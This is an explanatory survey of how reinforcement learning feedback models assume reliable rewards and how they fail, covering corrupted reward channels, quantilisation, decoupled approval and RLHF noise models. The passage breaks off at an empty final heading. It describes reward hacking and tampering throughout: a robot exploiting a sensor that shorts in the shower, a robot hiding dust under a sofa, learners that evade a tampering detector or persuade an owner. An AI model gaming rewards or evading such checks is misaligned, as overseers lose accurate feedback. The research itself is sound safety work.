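# Hand-written models of reliable feedback in reinforcement learning: what they assume and how they fail

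## What a feedback model is and what it means for one to be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score, the reward, as it can. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. A video game comes with a reward in the form of points. Outside games, the reward has to come from people, who provide ratings, choices between two options, demonstrations, commands, or a program that marks answers right or wrong. A feedback model is the assumption that connects these signals to what people really want. Designers usually write it by hand before training starts and don't change it afterward.

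Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot comes home every evening, glances round the living room and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The owner wants a clean floor and unbroken furniture, and the true reward is the score the robot's work that day deserves by that standard. The robot receives only the button press, which is called the observed reward, or feedback. The feedback can differ from the true reward when the owner is tired, hits the wrong button or doesn't look under the sofa.

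Training a robot simply to collect thumbs-ups also assumes a feedback model, an extreme one in which the signal is always right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about reward functions that engineers write by hand. It treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which needs its own observation model like any other piece of evidence. In one of its examples, a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dust ejects its dust in order to collect it again. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) calls it naive to read button presses of +1 and −1 literally as reward, because people rate a robot against what they expected of it, so a mediocre evening after a terrible week can earn a thumbs-up.

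### Reading a signal through a model

A feedback model is a conditional probability, P(feedback | true reward), that gives the likelihood of each signal for each true reward an outcome might have. Suppose a robot's designer assumes that the owner presses thumbs-up with probability 0.9 after a good evening and 0.2 after a bad one.

The robot finds shoes by the door. The owner wants them either put away or left alone, and at the start both are equally likely. The robot puts them away and gets a thumbs-up. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of a thumbs-up under that hypothesis, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "put away" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "leave alone". Dividing by the total gives "put away" a probability of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A second thumbs-up for the same act raises it to about 0.95.

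Under the literal model, the first press would have made one hypothesis 100 percent certain. If a thumbs-down followed the next evening for the same act, the two presses together would be impossible under either hypothesis, and Bayes' rule could not assign a probability to either one. Most designers therefore allow for some error, but they disagree about what kind.

When a person chooses between options, the usual allowance is the Boltzmann choice rule. It makes the probability of picking an option proportional to the exponential of its value:

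P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the true reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With only two options, a and b, the rule reduces to

P(a over b) = σ(β · (r(a) − r(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

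At β = 1, an owner comparing two evenings whose true rewards differ by 1 would pick the better one with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and so pick the worse one about 27 times in 100. If the true rewards differ by 3, that probability rises to σ(3) ≈ 0.95, and the owner would pick the worse one about 5 times in 100.

With two options, the Boltzmann rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as the prevalent basis for learning a reward from comparisons. Jeon and colleagues derive the general rule by supposing we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available. The Boltzmann rule is then the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. This is a reason to use it as a default, but it isn't evidence that people choose that way. Reward learning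 still typically assumes a teacher who is optimal or noisily optimal, according to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026).

It matters which comparisons a teacher gets wrong, as well as how many. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts a simulated Bradley–Terry teacher, whose mistakes fall mainly on close calls, with a teacher whose correct answers are flipped at a fixed rate of 10 or 15 percent, whether the comparison is easy or hard. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 separately to each pair of options, using labels flipped 10 percent of the time, gives an estimated difference of about 2.2 for every pair, whether the true difference is 1 or 50, because σ(2.2) ≈ 0.9.

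### Kinds of error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) separates random from systematic errors in the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) applies this distinction throughout a review of 58 studies and singles out the errors that a policy can exploit. These distinctions apply equally well to a person who gives feedback by pressing a button.

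An error is random if, for a given true reward, its probability does not depend on anything the learner can influence. For example, the owner might accidentally give the wrong rating one evening in ten, whatever the robot did.

A systematic error recurs whenever the situation or the response has a particular property. For example, the floor might look dirty in dim light, so the owner presses thumbs-down whenever the robot has left the blinds shut. The robot loses approval it deserved, but it can learn to open the blinds, which doesn't make the floor any dirtier.

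An exploitable error is a systematic error in the learner's favour that the learner can produce often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour that causes it. For example, if a cleaning robot's owner never looks under the sofa, the robot can get a thumbs-up by sweeping dust there.

A feedback model is wrong, or misspecified, when it doesn't match the process that produced the feedback. Errors in the feedback are not enough to make it wrong. If the owner slips one time in ten and the model allows for one slip in ten, the two agree. A mismatch can be in a single number. In one test in *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals together, the simulated labeller chooses at β = 0.01 while the learner assumes β = 5. For a difference of 1 in reward, the labeller picks the better option 50.2 percent of the time, while the learner's model expects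 99.3 percent. The model greatly underestimates the noise, but this gives the learner nothing to exploit. A model can also have the wrong form. If it assumes a fixed slip rate when the sofa causes the errors, no choice of rate will fix it.

Misspecification is easy to confuse with a failure of identifiability. A reward is identifiable if unlimited feedback, interpreted through a given model, would single it out, up to changes that do not affect behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of feedback as a function from reward functions to data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. This is harmless when both lead to the same policy. For instance, the Boltzmann rule depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward,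 so a careless owner with strong preferences can give the same feedback as a careful owner with mild ones. The ambiguity does no harm here, because multiplying every reward by three does not change which policy is best. It does matter if the owner only ever stands at the door, because they press the same buttons whether the reward is for a floor that is clean or for one that looks clean from the door, and those two rewards require different policies.

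A feedback model can also make a reward look identifiable when it isn't. If the designer wrongly assumes that the owner inspects the whole floor, the button presses single out an incorrect reward.

Regret measures the damage as the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. If each properly cleaned evening is worth one point, the best policy earns seven points a week, so if the robot's policy earns four, its regret is three. A learner can be mistaken about the reward and still have no regret if the mistake never changes what it does.

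### Why more data does not help

In the shoe example, if the owner wants the shoes left alone and the designer's model is right, ten evenings of putting them away should produce roughly two thumbs-ups and eight thumbs-downs. Each thumbs-up multiplies the odds in favour of "put away" by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each thumbs-down divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Ten evenings of feedback are therefore enough to correct the robot's initial ignorance, leaving odds of about 830,000 to 1 in favour of the correct hypothesis.

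Now suppose the owner barely looks, and presses thumbs-up on 80 percent of evenings out of politeness. After ten evenings, with eight thumbs-ups and two thumbs-downs, the same arithmetic gives odds of about 2,600 to 1 in favour of "put away", which is false. After twenty evenings at the same rate, the odds are about 7 million to 1. Neither hypothesis predicts a rate of 80 percent, but the 90 percent predicted by "put away" is closer than the 20 percent predicted by "leave alone".

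Bayesian learning behaves this way in general. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that when the true process lies outside the model, the learner's probabilities concentrate on whatever in the model is closest to that process in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the same result for a finite list of hypotheses, like the two about the shoes. The closest hypothesis predicts the feedback as well as the model allows, but it can still be wrong about the reward. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the effect of misspecification on the quantities one cares about ranges from "non-existent to profound", so someone has to check the model from outside.

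Steinhardt and Evans raised the worry for reward learning in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's actions.) In their main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational Alice would either do it on the first day or never. The real Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day. After six days of waiting, a learner that models her as rational apart from random noise is very confident that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does the work, the learner's estimate returns to roughly where it began, because noise is the only explanation its model allows for the whole episode. A second learner, whose model allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate costs,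 never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Accurate predictions of a person's behavior are weak evidence that a feedback model is right about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that correctly identifies the goal but makes a few small errors may well predict less accurately.

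Steinhardt's companion essay, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, separates this kind of failure from overfitting, where a model has too little data and fits noise. His example is a straight line fitted to many points on a curve. The line fits well where the points lie, but points from a different stretch of the curve would have given a different line.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in tasks with continuous actions, a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model can still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. The proof uses an adversarial construction that alters the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that end up in the data. Under a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times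 the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real demonstrator and the model. The condition means, roughly, that if raising the reward parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. The paper gives a simple navigation task that violates this condition but finds that many natural biases satisfy it, so better models of people should usually lead to better inferred rewards. However, the guarantee averages the model's error over the situations the demonstrator visited, and a learner that acts on the inferred reward may encounter different situations.

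### Why optimisation makes it worse

So far, the process that produces the feedback has been fixed. In reinforcement learning, the feedback changes the policy, and the situations the policy produces change too.

Suppose that early in training the robot cleans properly on 70 evenings out of 100, does a visibly poor job on 28, and sweeps the dust under the sofa on 2. The owner approves 90 percent of the proper evenings, 20 percent of the poor ones and 98 percent of the sofa evenings, when the visible floor is spotless. A designer who audits those 100 evenings finds that the owner approved about 25 percent of the bad ones. The model assumes 20 percent, which seems close enough. But sweeping dust under the sofa earns more approval than proper cleaning, so training shifts the policy towards it. By the end of training the robot does this every evening, and the owner wrongly approves 98 percent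 of bad evenings and gives more thumbs-ups than ever. The owner still judges each kind of evening as before, but the robot now always produces the one kind for which the model underestimates wrongful approval.

Egashira and colleagues observed this in language models learning arithmetic. Random errors, by definition, keep a constant rate throughout training. But when the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, its rate of false acceptance rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, and learning stalled below the level reached with a correct checker. A systematic error against the learner did much less harm. When a checker rejected correct answers in one particular format, the models dropped the format and reached about the same final score, but later. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their wider review that the structure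 of an error matters more than its rate. If so, a checker's error rate alone is not good evidence that it is reliable.

The policy can also leave the region where the feedback was sound even when no loophole rewards it for leaving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer wrote a reward for grass and dirt paths and did not consider lava. The reward is good on every terrain the designer had in mind, but its value on lava is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives onto the lava. They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence only about the environments it was written for, and plan cautiously elsewhere.

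### Three questions to ask of any feedback model

A learner must assume something about the errors in its feedback. A theorem shows that if it assumes nothing about how its reward may be corrupted, it has no guarantee of learning anything from that reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that a bad assumption can be worse than no reward learning at all, because a robot with a misspecified model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. Three questions help identify what a particular model assumes.

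1. What do the designers trust outright?
2. What form may the remaining errors take?
3. May those errors depend on what the learner does?

For the cleaning robot, the designer assumes without question that each press judges that evening's work and that the two approval rates, 0.9 and 0.2, are correct. The remaining errors occur at the fixed rates these imply, independently from one evening to the next. On the third question, the model allows no dependence, so a bad evening gets a thumbs-up one time in five wherever the robot has put the dust.

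## Trusted states and a cap on corrupted ones

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that a learner must assume something about the errors in its reward. The paper starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The world is always in one of a finite set of states, such as "robot in the kitchen". The learner chooses an action, which leads to a new state with some probability, and each state has a reward between 0 and 1. A corrupt reward MDP adds a corruption function, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward the learner observes there.

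The main example is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum, 1. C_s(r) is the observed reward in state s when the true reward is r, so C_shower(r) = 1 for every r. The sensor works in the kitchen, so C_kitchen(r) = r. The robot observes which room it is in and what the sensor reads, but it never observes r or C directly.

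The corruption function can also describe errors that don't come from broken sensors. In a boat-racing game, a learner scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. In this case, the function raises the observed reward on the loop. The learner can exploit both kinds of error by returning to the corrupt state repeatedly.

### Why no policy can do well without an assumption

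If the designers allow any combination of true reward function and corruption function, the proof pairs each world with a mirror image.

1. Take any world and replace every true reward r with 1 − r. Replace the corruption function C_s(x) with C_s(1 − x), which undoes the flip. The observed reward in the mirror world is then C_s(1 − (1 − r)) = C_s(r), the same as in the original.
2. A policy can respond only to what the learner observes, so it behaves identically in both worlds. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror.
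3. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original world, and m the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror is t − m. The policy's regret is therefore M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.
4. These two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
5. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world where this gap is widest gives the theorem: every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the worst possible.

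For example, suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 an hour, and baking cakes in the kitchen, where it observes 0. Either both readings are correct, or the true rewards are swapped. Compared with the best plan, spending all ten hours in the shower loses nothing if the readings are correct and ten points if the rewards are swapped. Baking for all ten hours loses ten points if the readings are correct and nothing if they are swapped. Splitting the time evenly loses five points in either case, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

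Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. A parallel theorem shows that one cannot infer what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how they plan.

### Safe states and the number q

To restore a connection between observed and true reward, Everitt and colleagues propose a two-part assumption. The designers first name a set of safe states, where the observed reward always equals the true one. The lab that built the robot could be one, since engineers can test the sensor there. The designers then assume that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

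The assumption puts no limit on the size of an error. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount, but all their examples violate this. In the shower, for example, the observed reward can be 1 when the true reward is 0. They also assume that the corruption function stays fixed, so the robot can choose whether to visit a corrupt state but cannot create one, for instance by building a box around itself that feeds it false readings. They list that possibility as an open problem.

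Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, and acts to maximise the expected true reward. The agent knows q and which states are safe. They also make the environment easy. The agent can never get trapped, it can stay in any state it likes, and good states are common. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − t of the risky states have a true reward of at least t, so at least half have a true reward of at least 1/2.

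The agent can still fail almost completely. Suppose ten risky rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two are corrupt. After visiting them all, an agent with nearly any prior will prefer a single room, say the one that shows 1.0. But that room could really be worth 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 could really be worth 1.0. Only two rooms would then be corrupt, which the cap allows, and the agent would see exactly the same rewards. It would therefore stay in its preferred room and lose 0.9 points at every step, forever. With n risky rooms, the loss is 1 − 1/n per step. A safe lab does not help, because visiting it reveals only the reward of being in the lab.

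This is a failure of identifiability rather than misspecification, since the agent's assumption is true and it reasons correctly from it.

This is a worst case, and two corrupt rooms placed at random would rarely include the agent's favourite. It still matters because, in the motivating examples, the corruption is what makes the learner prefer the corrupt states.

Repeated visits would help if the error came and went. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) limits how often observations are corrupted instead of how many states are. At each step, independently and with probability ε, an adversary may replace the reward with any number. If ε is 5 percent and the learner visits a room 1,000 times, about 950 of the readings are uncorrupted. The algorithm collects readings in batches and clips the extreme ones before averaging. It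 provably gets close to the right values, but an error that depends on ε remains no matter how many visits the learner makes. The guarantee does not cover the shower, because every reading there is corrupted.

### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, the one place where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the learner can observe the reward of one state while it is in another. In state s, it receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and a reading of the reward of s′, which may be blank if that reward can't be observed from s. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

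The safe set and the cap now apply to the state the learner is in when it gets a reading. If the kitchen is not corrupt, every reading the robot gets there is true, including readings about the shower. This suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is and not on which state the reading describes.

The smallest example has two states, A and B, with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In both states, the learner reads a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B. These readings must be correct, because any error would appear in both states and make both corrupt, exceeding the cap. An ordinary learner would read only A's reward, 0, while in A and only B's reward, 1, while in B. It could rule out only the possibility that A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, since both readings would then be wrong, leaving three possibilities.

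The two observers settle the matter here only because they agree. If they disagreed, the learner would know that one was corrupt but not which. To guarantee that the learner finds the truth whatever the readings, every state needs either

- at least one safe state from which the learner can observe it, or
- more than 2q states from which the learner can observe it.

A safe observer is right by assumption. With more than 2q observers, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right. These all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. The learner can therefore work out the entire true reward function in a finite expected time. The proof's bound on that time is very loose, at nearly 10^17 steps for a 5-by-5 grid with five actions. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that failed before goes to zero.

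Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare sources of feedback. With ordinary rewards, the robot observes each state's reward only from that state, so the condition is met only if there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations can meet it if the robot receives them in the lab. So can stories, which describe all sorts of situations and could be heard almost anywhere. Watching what a person does is a borderline case, because it mostly reveals the value of states the person could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which a robot always misreads a person's action in one state as a wish to stay there. No other state provides evidence about what the person prefers, so the robot stays.

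### Two observers, one fault

The majority vote depends on q being right, and designers can easily overlook a fault that corrupts several states at once. Suppose they set q = 1, and the robot can ask about the shower from the kitchen, the hall and the garage. Three is more than 2q, so the majority should be right according to the theorem. But the kitchen and hall microphones run through the same router, and a fault in the router turns every "no" into a "yes". If the true answer is "no", the robot hears two votes for the shower and one against, so the majority is wrong.

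The robot assumes that at most one observer is corrupt, so the only explanation that fits is that the garage is wrong. It becomes certain of this falsehood, and asking again doesn't help because the router introduces the same error each time. Unlike the Bayesian agent in the ten rooms, this robot has a misspecified model, because the cap limits the number of corrupt places but a single fault can corrupt several at once.

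If each of the three microphones had a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance of two or more being corrupt would be about 3 in 10,000. If two of them share a router that has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance is at least 1 in 100. Designers who test each microphone separately would measure the same 1 percent in both cases. Human raters who share a blind spot cause the same problem.

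If q were raised to 2, the robot would conclude that it can't tell, which is an improvement. But a guarantee would then require five observers, and it would fail if a fault reached three of them. One safe observer would settle the question however many others failed, but it would have to actually be safe, and the robot can't confirm that from its data.

A learner can also check a state's reward against those of nearby states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes smoothly from state to state and that corrupt states stand out as spikes. The designers supply a distance between states, and the rewards of two uncorrupted states may differ by no more than that distance. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate this limit and removes the worst ones until no violations remain.

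The tests used two small grids where most tiles show their true reward, from 6 to 10, and a few show 11 when the truth is 6. A standard learner went to a corrupt tile and earned 48 points of true reward per episode while observing 73. With the detection algorithm, the learner earned 64, the same as a learner that could see the true reward, but it needed about twice as many episodes. The algorithm's guarantee also requires that some optimal policy avoid all the corrupt states, which holds in only one of the two grids. The more basic weakness is that the algorithm looks for spikes in reward, and an error can be smooth. Dim light that makes every tile in half a room look slightly worse would not produce a spike, while a real treasure would produce one and could be mistaken for an error.

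### Choosing at random among good states

If the learner has no way to cross-check, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. The learner visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. A quantilising robot would look for many ways to get a high reading, including the shower, and choose one of them at random.

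Suppose the list has N states. At most q of them are corrupt and may be worth nothing, and the others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − q/N). A higher threshold makes the honest states on the list better but shortens the list, so the corrupt ones take up a larger share. If good states are as common as in the easy environment above, the best compromise among S states is δ = 1 − √(q/S), and the regret per step is at most

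1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97, the list has at least 32 states, and the regret is at most about 0.06. In the same kind of environment, the Bayesian agent's regret could be close to 1.

Randomness helps here because the corrupt states tend to be where a maximiser would go. If they were scattered at random, picking at random would gain nothing. Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with two states, an uncorrupted one worth nearly 1 and a corrupt one worth 0. Almost every action leads to the corrupt state, so a learner that sometimes acts at random will spend nearly all its time there, while a quantiliser has an even chance of picking either state.

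They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1 each. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, and with a softmax version that picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. Each learner had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step.

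| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

With four goal tiles, the average observed reward was 0.924 for Q-learning and 0.915 for the quantiliser with δ = 0.8. Q-learning therefore looked slightly better on observed reward, although its true reward was almost zero. The quantiliser's results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 with two and four goal tiles, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there for the rest of the run.

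All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should all produce the same list, the corrupt tile and the goal tiles. Choosing uniformly at random from that list would give average rewards of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 for one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals were close to these values, but with one goal the higher thresholds did far worse than 0.45, and the paper doesn't explain why. The grid also breaks the assumption behind the regret bound, since most of its tiles are worth only 0.1, so the experiment shows that quantilisation can help but doesn't test the theorem.

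Quantilisation gets harder when the learner can't stay in a good state. Picking at random among high-scoring policies doesn't work, because they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that picks among policies supported by different states, but say it is unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every policy. They are more hopeful about the boat race, where circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning. A quantiliser that gave up 20 percent of its score could choose from many policies that win.

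A gentler form of the idea is in use with current robot models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that generate N candidate actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. As N grows, the chosen action is more likely to be one whose predicted score is too high. In experiments with N = 75, the robots spread their choices over several high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one. This helped modestly, but no single amount of spreading was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

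### Rating one action while carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) brought back decoupled feedback in a more practical form. It addresses tampering, where a learner interferes with the process that delivers its feedback. Instead of a reward for each state, it uses approval, which is a supervisor's rating of a proposed action that already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The learner therefore only has to find the action with the highest approval now, and has no reason to set up an opportunity to tamper later.

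At each step the learner draws two independent actions from its policy. It carries out the first, and the supervisor rates the second, called the query. Training uses that rating to make the query action more or less likely. If the first action tampers with the feedback, the inflated rating goes to whichever action was drawn as the query.

Suppose a robot can either work, which deserves an approval rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating is given on that step. It currently does each half the time. If the supervisor rates the action the robot carries out, pressing the button gets 10 and working gets 1, so training favours the button. If the rated action is instead drawn separately from the one carried out, the button adds 10 on half of all steps, whichever action is being rated. Ratings for working then average 1 + 5 = 6 and ratings for pressing average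 0 + 5 = 5, which preserves the true difference of one point, so training favours work.

The proof generalises this example. It assumes that tampering adds some amount to the feedback, which may depend on the state the robot's action led to but not on the query. The expected update to the policy is then the same as it would be without corruption. Designers therefore don't need a cap on the number of corrupt states, but they do need the supervisor's approval to be accurate and the corruption to be independent of the query.

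Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the learner collects apples. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, and smaller ones worth 1 point lie in the open. The simulation stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the learner can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

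| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action carried out (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
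| Training on true rewards that the learner cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while Q-learning estimates the actions' values and chooses based on those estimates. Switching to approval produced most of the improvement. Learners without decoupling still threw the blocks when they came across them on the way to an apple, but they didn't seek them out. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering. The tampering detector worked well on a learner that had not trained against it, but a learner that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time without setting it off.

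Drawing the action and the query independently is not quite enough in Q-learning. Both come from the same policy, so whenever the policy favours tampering, the learner both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Queries about tampering then coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for queries the policy rarely makes. In a two-action test problem with 100 random starting points, the learner favoured the correct action most of the time in 98 percent of runs with the correction and 15 percent without it.

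The experiments provide little evidence about errors in human judgement, because the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues also say that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. For example, a cleaning robot might persuade its owner that dust under the sofa is good for the carpet. The owner would then approve whenever the robot asked about sweeping dust under the sofa, whatever it was doing when it asked. If the robot had merely put the owner in a generous mood, feedback would have risen equally for all its queries and the method would have worked.

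Later work examines where the approval comes from. *MONA* (2025), which also combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, notes that different ways of constructing approval leave different loopholes. A supervisor might rate an action by imagining how they would finish the plan themselves. This removes the incentive for schemes that the supervisor would almost never complete, but not for schemes they might complete without realising it. At the other extreme, a supervisor could run the whole plan in the real environment and approve whatever earned a high observed reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning and its problems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the supervisor with two trained predictors and uses the difference between the predicted probabilities of intended behaviour and of a hack. The designers then have to trust the examples used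 to train the predictors.

### Inferring trust from the learner's own training

All these methods need someone to say in advance what is reliable. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called Monitor–Trust–Regulator that works without reliability labels or an explicit model of the corruption. The monitor tracks how far the learner's policy drifts between updates, how consistently the learner prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, the trust component uses these measurements to sort experiences into two clusters, and gives each experience a weight equal to the probability that it belongs to the stable cluster. The regulator multiplies each experience's effect on learning by its weight.

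The no-free-lunch theorem applies to this learner too. The learner receives the same observations in a world and its mirror image, so it makes the same updates, its policy drifts by the same amount, and it assigns the same trust to the same experiences. Its internal measurements are calculated from its observations and its own random choices, so they can't add any information about the true reward.

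If the method works, it must rely on an added assumption. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a learner's internal dynamics carry slowly changing information about how credible its experience is. In practice, this means that misleading feedback makes learning less stable than accurate feedback does. This is in effect an assumption about corruption, and it excludes the shower example, where the sensor reads 1 on every visit. That feedback is perfectly consistent, and a policy that heads for the shower every time is very stable.

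Most of their tests use corruption that fits the assumption. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they replaced 30 percent of rewards with random values. The average score rose from 805 with a standard method to 854 with the trust weights, and the worst case rose from 383 to 634. The difference in averages is weak evidence because each method had only five runs and the standard deviations were above 100. The gain was much larger, from 1,054 to 1,914, when they randomised rewards only in one region of the state space. That corruption depends on the state, as the shower's does, but the false rewards are still random and don't consistently favour anything.

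In a test closer to the theorem, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30 percent of training, then restored the true signal. Trust was low at first and recovered afterwards. The reversal is the mirror-image construction apart from a constant. If it had lasted for the whole run, the observations would have been identical to those from an uncorrupted task with the opposite goal, so a learner that distrusted them would also have to distrust the feedback in that task. Low trust at the start is also hard to interpret, because a policy usually changes quickly early in training whatever the quality of its feedback.

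Their experiment with an image classifier gives a reason to doubt the assumption, because the classifier became more confident while the labels were consistently wrong. For the first 30 percent of training, every picture of a 3 was labelled 8, and every 5 was labelled 6. The classifier's uncertainty fell rapidly during this period and stayed low after the correct labels returned. Zhang and colleagues report that uncertainty distinguished the mislabelled period from the later one fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all the mislabelled steps came first, so any quantity that falls steadily during training would also have separated the two periods.

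## People who pick the better option with random slips

A designer who marks some states as safe trusts feedback according to where it comes from, but most training from human comparisons treats every answer as equally reliable. It assumes that a person shown two options usually picks the better one and that any mistakes are random.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this assumption practical for large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or score, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to predict a reward for each moment, and the policy trains on these predictions while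 the person continues to compare new clips. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The reward model needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues started from the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the left clip's total reward minus the right clip's, the person picks the left clip with probability σ(d). They then assumed that 10 percent of the time the person answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers land on the left clip, which gives

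P(left) = 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05.

The slip term reflects the assumption that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one clip is far better than the other. Under the plain rule, a rater comparing clips with d = 10 would be wrong about once in 22,000 comparisons, which is implausible for contractors who answered every three to five seconds. The slip term keeps the predicted error rate from falling below 5 percent.

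### The effect of one wrong label

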